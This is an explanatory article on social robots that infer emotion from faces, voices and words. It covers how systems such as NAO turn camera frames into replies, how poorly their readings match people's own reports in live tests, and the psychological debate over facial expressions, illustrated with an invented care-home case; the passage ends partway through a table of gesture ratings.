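# Social robots that sense emotion and adapt to it: consent, manipulation and misread feelings

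## How does a robot turn a face into a change of conversation?

A social robot interacts with people roughly as people interact with each other. It talks, turns its head to follow a face and moves its arms while it speaks. Schools, clinics and care homes use such robots as teaching aids, therapy tools and companions. Some, called affect-sensing robots, estimate how a person feels from a camera image, a tone of voice or the words spoken, and use the estimate to choose what to say or do next. The resulting change in the robot's words, voice, gestures or topic is called emotional adaptation.

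Social robots that respond to emotion draw on affective computing, the study of computers that recognise, express or influence emotion. Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) named the field in the mid-1990s and set out its programme in her 1997 book *Affective Computing*. Around the same time, Cynthia Breazeal, also at MIT, built Kismet, a robot head with large eyes and movable ears and lips. Kismet could detect praise or scolding from the pitch and rhythm of a voice, without recognising words, and changed its expression in response. The French company Aldebaran then brought social robots to market, supplying NAO, a humanoid 58 centimetres tall, to universities and schools from the late 2000s. Pepper, a larger robot on wheels, followed in 2014, and its makers said it could react to people "on an emotional level". According to Vision Systems Design's *Meet Pepper*,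 1,000 of the robots sold out in one minute.

NAO has had several owners since. The Japanese group SoftBank sold it, together with Pepper, to United Robotics Group, as Demaitre (2022) reported in *United Robotics Group Acquires SoftBank Robotics Europe and Service Robot Portfolio*. According to heise online's *Pepper and Nao rescued*, Aldebaran went bankrupt in February 2025, and that July the Shenzhen company Maxvision bought its core assets at auction. Maxvision paid 900,000 euros, according to Yicai Global's *China's Maxvision Plans Toy Robot Line After Buying Assets of French Android*. Its main business is systems for ports and transport, and it also develops face recognition. Its French subsidiary Maxtronics, founded in August 2025, now develops, sells and supports NAO. The reseller Generation Robots sells the current model, NAO6, from 8,000 euros (*Programmable Humanoid Robot NAO V6*).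 A successor, NAO7, was in development when Maxtronics published *NAO at IROS 2025*.

All of these machines depend on emotion inference, the step from a visible cue to a claim about what a person feels. A cue is a feature such as drawn-together brows or lowered corners of the mouth, which a camera can register and two observers can agree on without any opinion about the person's feelings. The inference can fail even when the software measured the cue perfectly, and one that does not match the feeling is a misreading. One way to check an inference is against self-report, meaning what the person says they feel. Tests of the software often use a different standard, such as the labels that annotators gave to photographs or the expression that researchers asked a volunteer to make, but neither of these establishes what anyone felt.

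In an invented case, a care home keeps a NAO robot on a side table in its lounge. Ruth, who is 82, sits two metres away, frowning at a crossword because the lamp is weak and her reading glasses are upstairs. She is not sad. If the robot's software classifies her as sad, that is a false positive, meaning that it detects a feeling she does not have. Across the room, Arthur, who buried his brother last week, smiles politely at everyone who passes. If the software labels him happy, its failure to detect his grief is a false negative.

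### From camera frame to spoken sentence

NAO has two cameras, one in the forehead and one at mouth level. They capture up to 30 images a second at up to 1280 × 720 pixels, with a view 61 degrees wide, according to *Improving Human–Robot Interaction by Enhancing NAO Robot Awareness of Human Facial Expression* (Filippini, Perpetuini and colleagues, 2021). The head turns through 239 degrees. By default, according to documentation from Maxtronics, the robot turns towards a stimulus such as a movement, checks whether a person is there and tracks anyone it finds. While nobody is using the robot, its software looks for people up to 3.5 metres away (Maxtronics, *Extractors management*). The cameras can therefore pick up Ruth even if she hasn't spoken to the robot or looked at it.

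The software next looks for a face in the frame and analyses the expression in that patch of the image. This leaves out most of the explanation for Ruth's frown, because the crossword and the lamp are not part of her face. The result also depends on how the camera sees her. Tanioka, Ueta and Sano (2024), in *Toward a Dialogue System Using a Large Language Model to Recognize User*, connected a laptop camera to a chatbot and found that the emotion scores shifted with the distance, brightness and angle of the face. NAO's built-in mood module, ALMood, has the same weakness, and Maxtronics' *ALMood* warns of low confidence when the camera does not see the face properly.

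Facial expression recognition comes next. This is software that assigns an emotion label, or a score for each of several labels, to an image of a face. It is usually a neural network that has processed thousands of photographs sorted by emotion, so what it reproduces is the sorters' idea of a sad face. The list of labels often follows the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions: happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, anger and disgust. NAO's list is shorter. An older edition of its documentation, *ALFaceCharacteristics API*, describes five scores, for neutral, happy, surprised, angry and sad, which always add up to 1 unless detection fails. There is no score for concentrating, squinting or being in pain, so a face that shows one of these still has to be divided among the five. Suppose Ruth's frown comes out as sad 0.41, angry 0.33, neutral 0.20, surprised 0.04 and happy 0.02. (The same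 older software also estimates age, on a scale that stops at 75.)

Other systems replace the labels with two scales: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to highly activated. The scales suit moods that are hard to name and can record changes too small to change a label. But they group together feelings that call for very different replies, such as fear and anger, which are both unpleasant and highly activated. NAO combines labels and scales. According to Maxtronics' *ALMood API*, its mood module returns a valence from −1 to 1 for the person, along with separate scores for calm, anger, joy, sorrow, laughter, excitement and surprise, each with a confidence value. The module's general scale from calm to excited is based on noise and movement and describes the room, not the person. Filippini and colleagues built their own network partly to give NAO an estimate of a person's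 arousal.

Emotion readings from single frames jump around, so designers smooth them over time. ALMood updates once a second and takes account of the previous state and of context, such as a smile that has gone on too long. *Designing Empathetic Companions* (Nardelli, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2025) describes a system for the robot Navel that keeps the most probable expression in a five-second sliding window. A half-second wince may not affect the result. A very short window, though, can catch Ruth just as she squints at a crossword clue. Tanioka and colleagues left open whether their chatbot should receive the average over a period, the maximum, or the expression at the moment the user sends a message. These can all differ for the same face.

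Many systems then combine the face with other evidence, a step engineers call fusion. Faria, Godkin and da Silva Ayrosa (2025), in *Advancing Emotionally Aware Child–Robot Interaction with Biophysical Data and Insight-Driven Affective Computing*, distinguish two ways to do it. Early fusion joins the raw data from all sources before any classification. Late fusion classifies each source separately and then combines the results, which makes it easier to allow for one unreliable source but loses detail from the raw data. Late fusion can also hide disagreement between sources. For example, if cheerful words score +0.6 and a gloomy face scores −0.6, they average to a neutral 0.

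NAO as sold has fewer signals to combine than Pepper. ALMood draws on facial expression, smile, head angle, gaze, touch and the meaning of spoken words. It can also use tone of voice, but Maxtronics' *ALVoiceEmotionAnalysis API* marks that component "Pepper only". If Ruth answered the robot in a shaking voice, NAO's own software could use her words but not her tone. Faria and colleagues added speech emotion analysis to run alongside face analysis in sessions between children and a NAO.

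The numbers usually have to be converted into a word before they can trigger a behaviour. ALMood publishes "positive", "neutral" or "negative" whenever its confidence exceeds 0.4. It reduces Ruth's five scores to "negative", which hides the near tie between sad and angry. A developer who instead reads the expression scores and takes the highest gets "sad", and loses the 59 per cent of the total that went to other expressions. Programmers can still request the richer data, but the simplest recipes do not use them. In Maxtronics' *Face Characteristics*, a lesson for beginners, the developer drags boxes onto a screen so that each of five expression labels triggers one of five spoken lines.

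The last step is a rule, or a language model, that turns the word into behaviour. Maxtronics' *ALMood Tutorials* give an example close to Ruth's case. The robot asks how things are going. If the person says "fine" while frowning, it replies, "Hmm, you don't seem ok." If the valence stays negative for two seconds, it plays a sad sound and says, "What's wrong. Do you want to talk about it?" The tutorial describes the second case as the robot detecting "that you are sad", but the code checks only whether the valence has stayed "negative". Anger would trigger the same response, and concentrating on a hard crossword could too.

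The robot can gesture and make sounds as it speaks, and sometimes the inferred emotion triggers these without any speech. In another example from the tutorials, the robot responds to a three-second frown with an animation and no words. NAO's software also computes a mood for the robot itself, which Maxtronics' *ALRobotMood* derives from the battery level and the mood of the people nearby. A low battery and a frowning resident both push it towards "negative". The person's reaction to the robot can then become the next input. In one sample program, the robot says "You look great today!" and spends the next three seconds classifying the response.

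### Fixed rules, prompts and continuous tracking

In the tutorial code, the developer decides in advance what the robot will do for each result. *Social Assistive Robotics for Autistic Children* (Brighenti, Gena and colleagues, 2020) describes a research version built at the University of Turin. The NAO robot takes a photograph and sends it to a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, which passes it to either Microsoft's Azure platform or a program from the University of Bari. The service returns a score for each emotion, and the robot plays the animation assigned to the highest-scoring one. If the service finds no face, the robot says it could not recognise the emotion and asks the person to try again. A separate component rates the user's spoken sentences from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) and picks a reply to match, but the team had not yet connected it to the facial recognition system.

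A therapist can check a system like this completely, because the list of possible animations is short and each has one known cause. Its weakness is that it uses only the highest-scoring emotion. A face scored 0.34 sad and 0.33 angry gets the same animation as one scored 0.95 sad, and a tiny change in lighting can change the animation. Autistic children also may not show feelings in the way the software expects. Brighenti and colleagues planned a later phase to find or build recognition software for these children. At the time of the paper, they had tried the robot only with neurotypical users, in demonstration tasks.

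Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, allow a looser design. The developer adds the emotion data to the prompt, the text that the model receives, instead of writing a reply for each emotion. In the system of Tanioka and colleagues, the user's "Hello." goes to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, followed by seven emotion scores in brackets. For one smiling face, these included happy 0.48, sad 0.22, neutral 0.14 and fear 0.12. A fixed rule would have kept only "happy", but the model received all seven scores and could in principle have treated the smile as doubtful. It replied that it was great to see the user feeling happy.

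That test used printed pictures instead of live users. The team generated four images of one woman (neutral, smiling, angry and sad) with an image model, printed them and held them up to the laptop camera. The replies differed, and the team concludes that the model can adapt to clear expressions such as happiness and anger. But the angry and sad faces drew almost the same reply, an offer to listen and an assurance that the user was not alone, though a person who is angry at a receptionist may want something else. Even the neutral face, with only the word "Hello.", drew a question about the user's feelings and a reminder that those feelings were valid. The team did not report a run without the emotion scores, so it is hard to know whether the scores caused these replies or the model would have talked that way regardless. The difference hardly matters for Ruth, who would get the sympathy in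 either case.

*PERCY* (Meng, Althubyani and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to ARI, a moving, talking humanoid robot with a depth camera. A network classifies the user's face as happy, sad, angry, confused, fearful, disgusted or neutral, and VADER rates the user's transcribed words with a dictionary of positive and negative terms. The system merges the two results into one state and puts it into a prompt for GPT-4, together with a profile of the user and the conversation so far. The same state also selects a ready-made facial expression and arm gesture from the robot's library, so only the words are new each time. "Confused" is a useful addition and might suit Ruth better than any state on NAO's list.

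Timing is a constraint in this design. PERCY waits for 1.5 seconds of silence to be sure that the user has finished, then takes another 1.7 seconds on average to respond. It also updates its reading of the user only when the user speaks. If Arthur says something cheerful and his face falls a moment later, PERCY will not detect the change until he speaks again.

*AV-EmoDialog* (2024), a paper on dialogue systems rather than robots, argues against classifying emotion before generating a reply, because fixed classes lose the nuance in a face and a voice before the language model can use it. It instead feeds features from the user's video and speech directly into the model. A robot built this way would not have to label Ruth simply as "sad". But a misreading would be harder to trace, because a carer looking into an odd remark would have fewer intermediate results to inspect.

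Fluid-Xpress follows the face as it changes, including while the language model is still working on its answer. Kang, Alitai and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid-Xpress*, divide the work between two loops. The fast loop samples valence and arousal about once a second and adjusts the robot's face at once: it mirrors a positive expression, shows support for a negative one and tries to calm a highly aroused one. The slow loop interprets the words and produces the spoken reply. Because the system keeps a series of readings, it can also measure how steady they are, with a statistic called the mean squared successive difference:

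MSSD = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)²

Here x₁ to xₙ are successive readings of valence or of arousal, so the MSSD is the average squared jump from one reading to the next. If Ruth's valence falls evenly through 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, every jump is 0.2 and the MSSD is 0.04. If it flickers between −0.1 and −0.5 because she keeps tilting her head towards the lamp, every jump is 0.4 and the MSSD is 0.16. Fluid-Xpress combines this figure with a measure of how often sharp changes occur to produce a stability score between 0 and 1. When stability is low and arousal is rising, it labels her state "cognitive overload". The calculation cannot distinguish an unstable mood from an unstable measurement, and in this example a real decline in Ruth's mood looks steadier than the flicker caused by her head movements.

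The system also compares the valence of the user's words with that of the face. It treats a gap of more than 0.5 as a possible "masked emotion", and so makes use of a disagreement that averaging would hide. In one conversation that Kang and colleagues report, a participant said "I'm fine, really" with a sad expression, and the robot answered, "You say you are fine, but you seem a bit down." NAO's tutorial has a much simpler rule that does the same when a user says "fine" while frowning. The designers of both systems assume that the face is more reliable than the words, an assumption that does not come from the data. It would also serve Arthur badly, because his face and words agree but are both wrong.

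When the system detects a high-risk state such as overload, it skips the language model and uses a prepared response, such as a calming expression with a breathing guide. The most elaborate of these designs therefore reverts to a fixed rule when a mistake could do the most harm. Kang and colleagues tested it with eight female students, who each spoke with the robot for two five-minute sessions per version. This is enough to show that the mechanism runs, but not much more.

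### Changing a conversation and starting one

A robot can use an inferred emotion to change a conversation already under way, or to help start one that nobody asked for, which is called proactive initiation. PERCY, as described in its paper, does only the first, because it reads the user's emotion only once the user speaks. The offer to talk in the tutorial is also part of an existing conversation, because the robot has already asked how things are going. If Ruth had greeted the NAO and then frowned, she would at least have expected a reply, and she could have told it about the crossword.

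Fluid-Xpress falls somewhere between the two. It greets a person as soon as it detects a face, and uses their expression only to set the emotional tone of the greeting. It classifies the expression as positive, negative or neutral from the first 12 video frames, which take less than half a second at 30 frames a second. The Navel system goes further by inferring people's emotions continuously, even between interactions, and feeding them to a planning component that can make the robot act first. Nardelli and colleagues present this as a way to make the robot proactive instead of passive.

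NAO has the software to do the same thing. When it is on but idle (the "solitary state"), it can start an activity by itself when a set condition is met. The standard example in Maxtronics' *Launch trigger conditions* is that at least one person has stood in a certain zone near the robot for three seconds, which doesn't involve emotion. But conditions can also use signals from other modules, and ALMood runs in the solitary state. So, with a line or two of code, a developer could also require that the person's valence has been "negative" for two seconds, and attach the tutorial's sentence to that condition. The NAO on the side table would then turn to Ruth, who has not said a word to it, and ask her what is wrong.

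## How well can a robot tell what a person feels?

Before the NAO asks Ruth what is wrong, its software classifies her frown as a sad expression and infers that she feels sad. Researchers can check the classification against annotators' labels, but to check the inference they usually have to ask her. A program can agree with the annotators perfectly and still misread people. Ruth is frowning because she is trying to read a crossword clue. If ten annotators labelled a photograph of her "sad", the software would be scored as correct for giving the same label, even though she doesn't feel sad.

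### What a benchmark score measures

Developers usually report accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of examples with agreed answers. One of the most common for faces is FER2013, which has 35,887 small greyscale photographs sorted into seven expressions (Ekman's six emotions and neutral). Yahyaoui, Oujabour and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-face emotion detection for effective Human-Robot Interaction*, trained 15 networks on it for Tiago++, a mobile humanoid robot, and tested each on 3,589 photographs. Accuracy ranged from 66 to 72 per cent. The most accurate network took up 3,900 megabytes, so the team chose a 139-megabyte network for the robot that had scored 70 per cent in the same test.

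The software is more accurate than people, who score about 65.5 per cent on the same photographs, according to a figure cited by Filippini and colleagues. Software can beat people here because an answer counts as right if it matches the photograph's label in the dataset, and the network has trained on tens of thousands of those labels, including their quirks.

Yahyaoui and colleagues also calculated how far chance might have affected their scores. For the network on the robot, their formula gives a narrow range of about 68 to 72 per cent. This range accounts only for chance differences between one set of FER2013 photographs and another. It doesn't account for conditions in a care home lounge, where the light may be dim and the person may be looking at something else.

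Adding voice and words raises benchmark scores a little. Jiang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A LLM-Based Robot Partner with Multi-modal Emotion Recognition*, combined all three sources in a system intended for uses such as elder care. It reached 74.15 per cent on IEMOCAP, a dataset of recorded dialogues between actors, with emotion labels from annotators. The score therefore measures how well the software recognises the emotions that annotators perceived in a performance.

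Filippini and colleagues came closer to real use by putting people in front of a NAO robot. The robot asked 19 adults to make happy, sad, angry, frightened, surprised and neutral faces and hold each for 20 seconds. The researchers compared the robot's labels with those of FaceReader 7, a commercial expression recognition program. NAO's own module agreed with FaceReader 65 per cent of the time, and the team's new network, which had scored 69 per cent on FER2013, agreed 77 per cent. The researchers suggest that holding the expressions steady helped. Because the volunteers were posing, the test cannot show whether NAO can detect sadness that a person feels.

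The averages also combine very uneven results. NAO's module identified 61 per cent of the faces that FaceReader classed as angry, but only 22 per cent of its "angry" labels matched FaceReader's. For sadness the figures were 53 and 63 per cent. The new network identified 91 per cent of the happy faces, but only 44 per cent of its "happy" labels were correct. Bamforth (2024), in *Multimodal Emotion Recognition Software to Facilitate Human-Robot Interaction*, cites the 91 per cent figure as evidence that current systems readily recognise happy expressions, but in that passage mentions neither the 44 per cent figure nor the fact that the volunteers were posing.

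Filippini and colleagues also asked five volunteers to hold an expression while slowly turning their heads. The new network identified the expression correctly 83 per cent of the time when the person faced the robot and 38 per cent when the head was turned about 26 degrees to the side. It still found the face in 95 per cent of the frames at that angle, so the robot would almost always have had a label to act on. A robot on a side table will often see people at such an angle.

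### Forty conversations with a Sanbot

*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) tested emotion recognition in live conversation against participants' own reports of what they felt. The 13 women and 7 men were aged 22 to 90, with an average age of 55. In a laboratory, each person had two unscripted conversations of about five minutes each with a Sanbot Elf, a humanoid robot running a language model. For each conversation, the researchers set a topic, a role such as friend or psychologist, and an emotion for the robot to evoke without naming it. The target emotion varied in the first conversation, with surprise and disgust the most common, and was happiness for everyone in the second.

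After each conversation, participants reported which emotion they had experienced, using a chart with valence on one axis and arousal on the other. Dragut and colleagues compared these reports with the output of SilNet, a network that classified facial expressions, and GPT-4, which analysed the person's words after every three turns. They scored the two programs separately and report no result for a combined estimate.

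SilNet found disgust in 14 of the 40 conversations and anger in 11. The participants mostly reported happiness (14), calmness (9) and attention (8), although another passage of the paper implies seven calm conversations. SilNet detected disgust in five of the eight conversations in which people said they had been attentive. Its overall accuracy was 23.8 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for picking one of six labels at random.

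Even 23.8 per cent, or five correct answers out of 21, is generous, because it excludes every conversation in which the participant reported a state that SilNet has no label for, such as calmness or attention. Across all 40 conversations, SilNet was right 12.5 per cent of the time. Random guessing would get at least five of the 21 right about one time in four, so the result gives little reason to think that SilNet detected anything.

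GPT-4's analysis of the words matched the self-report in 45 per cent of the 40 conversations. It was right in 12 of the 14 happy conversations, two of the three sad ones and the only one reported as disgust. But it recognised attention in only one of eight cases, calmness in two of nine and neutrality in neither of two. By these counts, GPT-4 scored 71 per cent on the 21 conversations that SilNet had labels for, so the words were far more informative than the face. Neither program was much use for the quiet states, which made up nearly half of what people reported.

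There is also reason for caution about the advantage of words. A program that ignored the participants and always answered "happiness" would have been right in 35 per cent of all the conversations, and in 67 per cent of the 21. Twelve of the 14 happy reports came from the second round, in which the robot was steering everyone towards happiness, so software that responded only to the cheerful topic would have scored well. It is also unclear from the paper whether GPT-4 analysed the conversation in the same session in which it was told to evoke happiness. If it did, the instruction already gave it part of the answer.

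Dragut and colleagues found that word analysis also confuses the subject of a story with the mood of the storyteller. One participant recalled having been scared, but added that it had seemed a little funny once the other person turned out to be fine. GPT-4 tended to treat such memories as current negative feelings. Arthur could cause the opposite error by talking brightly about the football. Ruth has not spoken, so a robot deciding whether to approach her has to rely on the weaker of the two sources.

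| System | Material | Standard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahyaoui and colleagues, face | FER2013 photographs | Dataset labels | 70% |
| Jiang and colleagues, face, voice and words | Recordings of actors | Annotators' labels | 74% |
| Filippini and colleagues, NAO's own module | Faces posed for a NAO | FaceReader 7 | 65% |
| Filippini and colleagues, new network | Faces posed for a NAO | FaceReader 7 | 77% |
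| Dragut and colleagues, face | Live conversation with a Sanbot | Self-report | 24% |
| Dragut and colleagues, words | Live conversation with a Sanbot | Self-report | 45% |

The drop between the upper and lower rows is large, but the networks, label sets and people all differ, so it does not show how one system's performance would change outside the laboratory. Only the last two rows come from conversation, and only they use the participants' own accounts as the standard. The Sanbot study used a single facial network and a language model from 2023, so newer models might do better.

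### The "poker face"

Dragut and colleagues attribute SilNet's errors to a "poker face" effect. In their account, people concentrate when they talk to a robot. They may also feel tested or find it unnatural to chat with a machine, so they furrow their brows or keep their faces still even when they are calm or enjoying themselves. The questionnaires are consistent with this explanation. Participants placed themselves at about 4 out of 5 on a scale from frustrated to satisfied, but only around 2.5 on a scale from relaxed to energetic. After the second conversation, they rated the statement that the robot understood their emotions 4.0 out of 5 on average, so they had apparently not noticed the errors.

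The explanation is plausible and fits Ruth at her crossword, but the study doesn't establish it because the researchers report no human labels for the same faces. If annotators had watched the videos and also seen disgust, the participants' faces would have been misleading, and a better network could not have helped. If the annotators had seen people concentrating instead, the error would have come from SilNet.

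SilNet's list of labels, like NAO's, may be part of the problem. A chance level of 16.7 per cent implies six options, apparently none of them neutral. Participants described two conversations as neutral, and SilNet's label for each was anger or disgust. Adding labels for "neutral" and "concentrating" might have prevented some of these errors, even if the network measured the face no better.

Some of the disgust readings may have been right for a moment. The robot was trying to evoke disgust in five of the first-round conversations, and in some of them it brought up insects that feed on carrion. A participant could have grimaced at that and still summed up the five minutes as "attention". But five conversations cannot account for all 14 readings of disgust. Dragut and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory may also have made people stiffer than they would be at home, and they plan to repeat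 the work in people's houses.

### Do feelings produce the expected faces?

Psychologists disagree about whether a face reliably shows what a person feels. If it did, better cameras and neural networks would eventually let robots read emotions from faces. *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) describes the two main positions. In the "basic emotion" view, emotions are part of human biology and faces display them. In the constructivist view, people build emotions out of social experience, so a facial movement has no meaning fixed in advance.

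In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies of adults in several cultures, of children and of people blind from birth. They accept that people smile when happy, frown when sad and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but argue that the link is too weak to diagnose what someone feels. A robot will produce false negatives where reliability is low, meaning that a feeling does not consistently produce its expected expression. It will produce false positives where specificity is low, meaning that an expression is not limited to one feeling. For example, people also scowl when they are concentrating or confused.

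Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the facial expression expected for an emotion appeared in 19 per cent of emotional episodes on average. A later version of that analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), put the average at 13 per cent for complete expressions and 23 per cent if partial ones count. It found a correlation of 0.30 between the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On these figures, a robot that relied on the textbook expression would miss more than three quarters of the episodes, even if its software measured every face without error.

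*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply, draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It points out that the association is about one and a half times as large as the average effect in social psychology. It also objects to some of the analysis choices, such as leaving studies of "amusement" out of the main results for happiness, and argues that a fuller set of studies would have shown a stronger link.

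Both sides can be right, because they apply different tests. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings and facial expressions are connected, but it is a poor basis for judging one person. Suppose that feelings and expressions both follow a bell curve, and that a robot guesses that someone's sadness is above average whenever their sad expression is above average. With a correlation of 0.30, it would be right about 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for tossing a coin. That difference is very useful to a psychologist comparing two groups of a hundred people, but much less useful to a robot making a single guess about Ruth.

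There is much less evidence on specificity, because most of the pooled studies did not report how often an expression appeared without the feeling. The "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, is widely thought to show real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies that looked for it in judo fighters who had just won a match. In one, 8 of 55 winners produced the smile, all of them while interacting with other people, and in the other, 25 of 119 did. Whether winners were facing an audience predicted the smile better than how happy they felt. Arthur's smile at passers-by is social in the same way.

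People do produce the textbook faces when asked to. In studies that Barrett and colleagues review, students from several countries posed expressions for named emotions, and their faces matched the expected patterns much better than spontaneous faces do. This helps explain why software scores well on volunteers who pose for a robot. The volunteers share the same idea of a sad face as the people who labelled the training photographs. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, however, describes a study in which professional actors portrayed the same emotion with many different facial movements and made similar faces for different emotions.

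People who defend inferring emotion from expressions have a better argument than the textbook faces. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) argue in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* that researchers have been looking for too few emotions. Several members of the team work at Hume AI, an emotion AI company. The team collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. Participants could choose from 34 emotions to describe what they felt, and human annotators labeled the faces using 42 terms, including "calmness" and "concentration". From these and similar labels, a statistical model could distinguish at least 12 kinds of experience.

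The model predicted average experiences much better than individual ones. When the researchers averaged the facial expressions of everyone who had watched a video, the model's predictions correlated with the average reported experience at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With the recording of a single viewer, the correlations fell to 0.26 and 0.14. Cowen and colleagues attribute the fall to large differences in how individuals react to the same thing. So a camera on a cinema audience might show quite accurately which scenes are sad, but a robot looking at one resident has about as much information as the model had with a single viewer.

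Even these figures don't directly show how accurate a robot would be. The model used one viewer's face to predict what viewers in general had felt, not what that viewer had felt. The faces were also livelier than everyday ones. After some people in a pilot version said they had held back, the researchers added the instruction "Use your face expressively." Participants who followed this instruction, which care home residents don't receive, would have been less likely to keep a blank face.

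### Is self-report the right standard?

Low agreement with self-report counts against the software only if self-report is a fair standard. Barrett and colleagues note that people can be in an emotional state without being aware of it, or be aware of a feeling but unable to put it into words, a difficulty known as alexithymia. Participants in the Sanbot study also had to sum up five minutes as one emotion afterwards and report it to the experimenters. Some may have reported boredom as "calmness" out of politeness. If Arthur had taken part, smiled throughout and said that he felt happy, a program that labelled him happy would have been marked correct, whatever he actually felt.

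The other ways to check what a person feels are worse. No measurement of the body identifies an emotion by itself: in anger, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same. Brain scans have revealed patterns for particular emotions, but according to Barrett and colleagues these differ from study to study. Outside observers can only infer the emotion, as the robot does. Barrett and colleagues therefore object when researchers call a match between a face and any of these standards "accuracy". The researchers have measured agreement between two judgements, and this is true of both SilNet's 23.8 per cent and benchmark scores.

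Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that more annotators and more confident software would not remove the ambiguity. Suppose Ruth frowns over a crossword, and three of five annotators call the frown sad while two call it concentration. Asking 500 more people would give a better estimate of the split, perhaps 58 to 42, but people would still disagree because the frown is ambiguous. In practice, a dataset has only a handful of annotators for each face, too few to estimate the split when there are many possible labels. A network trained on such data can still output "sad" with 95 per cent confidence, but that number measures how strongly the network favours one label and doesn't take the crossword into account.

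Inoshita concludes that the person who has an emotion should have the final say over what it means, but makes clear that the statistics alone are not enough to establish this. The conclusion also needs a moral premise, that a system should not have authority over something it cannot recover, and a factual one, that the person has access to context that observers lack. The factual premise is strong in Ruth's case, since she knows about the lamp and the missing glasses. It is weaker for someone who has lost track of where they are or why they are upset. Self-report is therefore the best general standard available, and a reasonable one for most adults, as long as nobody treats it as a direct view of the feeling.

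### Age, culture and illness

An average accuracy can conceal a group for whom the software hardly works. The clearest evidence of a group difference here concerns culture. Cowen and colleagues found that facial reactions in Japan were much less intense than those in North America and Europe for many emotions, including joy and disgust, although people reported similar experiences. A model that they had trained in one country made worse predictions in the other. Most of the loss disappeared when they rescaled the expressions by country:

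z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the strength of an expression, m is the average strength in that country and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely strengths vary around that average. In a country where smiles average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a smile with a strength of 0.3 has a z of 2, which makes it unusually broad. Where smiles average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same smile has a z of −0.5, slightly weaker than usual. A robot without this correction could overlook real pleasure in one country or mistake polite interest for delight in another.

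The finding has limits. The Japanese sample had only 61 people, though each watched many videos. The human annotators were in the United States, and English speakers in India had rated the clips that trained the facial network, so no Japanese observers judged the Japanese faces. Rescaling by country would be a crude fix for a robot, which would have to guess or ask where someone comes from. Comparing each person's expression with their usual one might work better, and would help with a resident who always frowns over the crossword, but the robot would have to observe each person for some time first.

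Age matters a great deal for care robots, but the live tests show almost nothing about how it affects accuracy. The Sanbot participants ranged from 22 to 90, but Dragut and colleagues do not report accuracy by age, and 20 people would have been too few for a meaningful comparison. Everyone in the NAO test was between 27 and 38, so the 65 per cent for NAO's own module so far applies only to young adults holding a pose. Filippini and colleagues name infants, elderly people and sick people as groups for future studies.

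Researchers already use such software on older people as if its accuracy were settled. Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, filmed 35 people with an average age of 78 while they talked with a human and with the robot Navel. A hidden operator chose Navel's replies. An open-source network then sorted the participants' facial expressions into seven emotions, and the researchers treated the results as a more objective sign of how participants reacted than the participants' own reports. The procedure they describe for the facial data does not compare the results with what participants said they felt. If the network confuses concentration with anger or disgust, as SilNet may have done, the error will affect the conclusion about whether older people accept the robot.

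Filippini and colleagues break down their errors by expression and head angle, and Dragut and colleagues by reported emotion, but neither team does so by skin colour, so it is unclear whether their networks work equally well for everyone. Filippini's network converts every image to greyscale, but this does not rule out a difference, because it removes hue and keeps differences in lightness and contrast.

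Some of the studies excluded people with conditions that are common in the places where companies and researchers want to use social robots. Dragut and colleagues accepted only participants with no known cognitive impairment or neurological disorder, which ruled out people with dementia or Parkinson's disease. Yamamoto and colleagues excluded people with diagnosed dementia. Parkinson's disease often stiffens the facial muscles, so a person who is amused may barely smile, a symptom doctors call a masked face. A network trained on ordinary photographs would probably class such a face as neutral or sad, though none of the robot studies described here measured how often this happens.

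The Turin team had also not yet tried its NAO system with the autistic children it was meant for. The standard faces may be a poor guide for this group. Barrett and colleagues note that some treatment programmes teach autistic people to match posed faces with emotion words, and that the skill transfers poorly to everyday life. The software learns much the same matching from similar pictures.

Even if researchers recruited people from these groups, they would struggle to measure error, because some participants may be unable to report what they feel. Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, is more common among autistic people than in the general population, and a person with advanced dementia may be unable to answer a question about the last five minutes. Where self-report fails, researchers would have to rely on relatives or carers who know the person well.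 They too would be inferring what the person feels, but from years of acquaintance, and a carer who had seen Arthur before the funeral might notice what his smile conceals.

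## What happens when the robot responds to the right feeling, or the wrong one?

Designers make robots respond to emotion because people respond to each other's emotions. A teacher slows down when a child looks lost, and a nurse drops the small talk when a patient is in pain. A robot that carries on regardless seems inattentive, even if everything it says is correct. Adaptation might be worth having despite the errors found in live tests if it helped people enough when the robot was right. But it is easier to show that people like an adaptive robot than that they benefit from it.

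### Do people prefer a robot that adapts?

Chen and Bian (2026), in *Real-Time Synchronized Interaction Framework for Emotion-Aware Humanoid Robots*, built a system called ReSIn-HR that fits the NAO robot's gestures to the emotion of a conversation. It estimates valence and arousal from the user's speech. A language model then writes a reply and plans movements to go with it. The software adjusts the plan to the length of the spoken sentence and the limits of NAO's joints. Twenty people rated the system's gestures and those of five simpler versions on seven-point scales.

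| Version | Gestures suit the words | Gestures convey the emotion | Natural overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed library of gestures | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Speech timing only | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Text only | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
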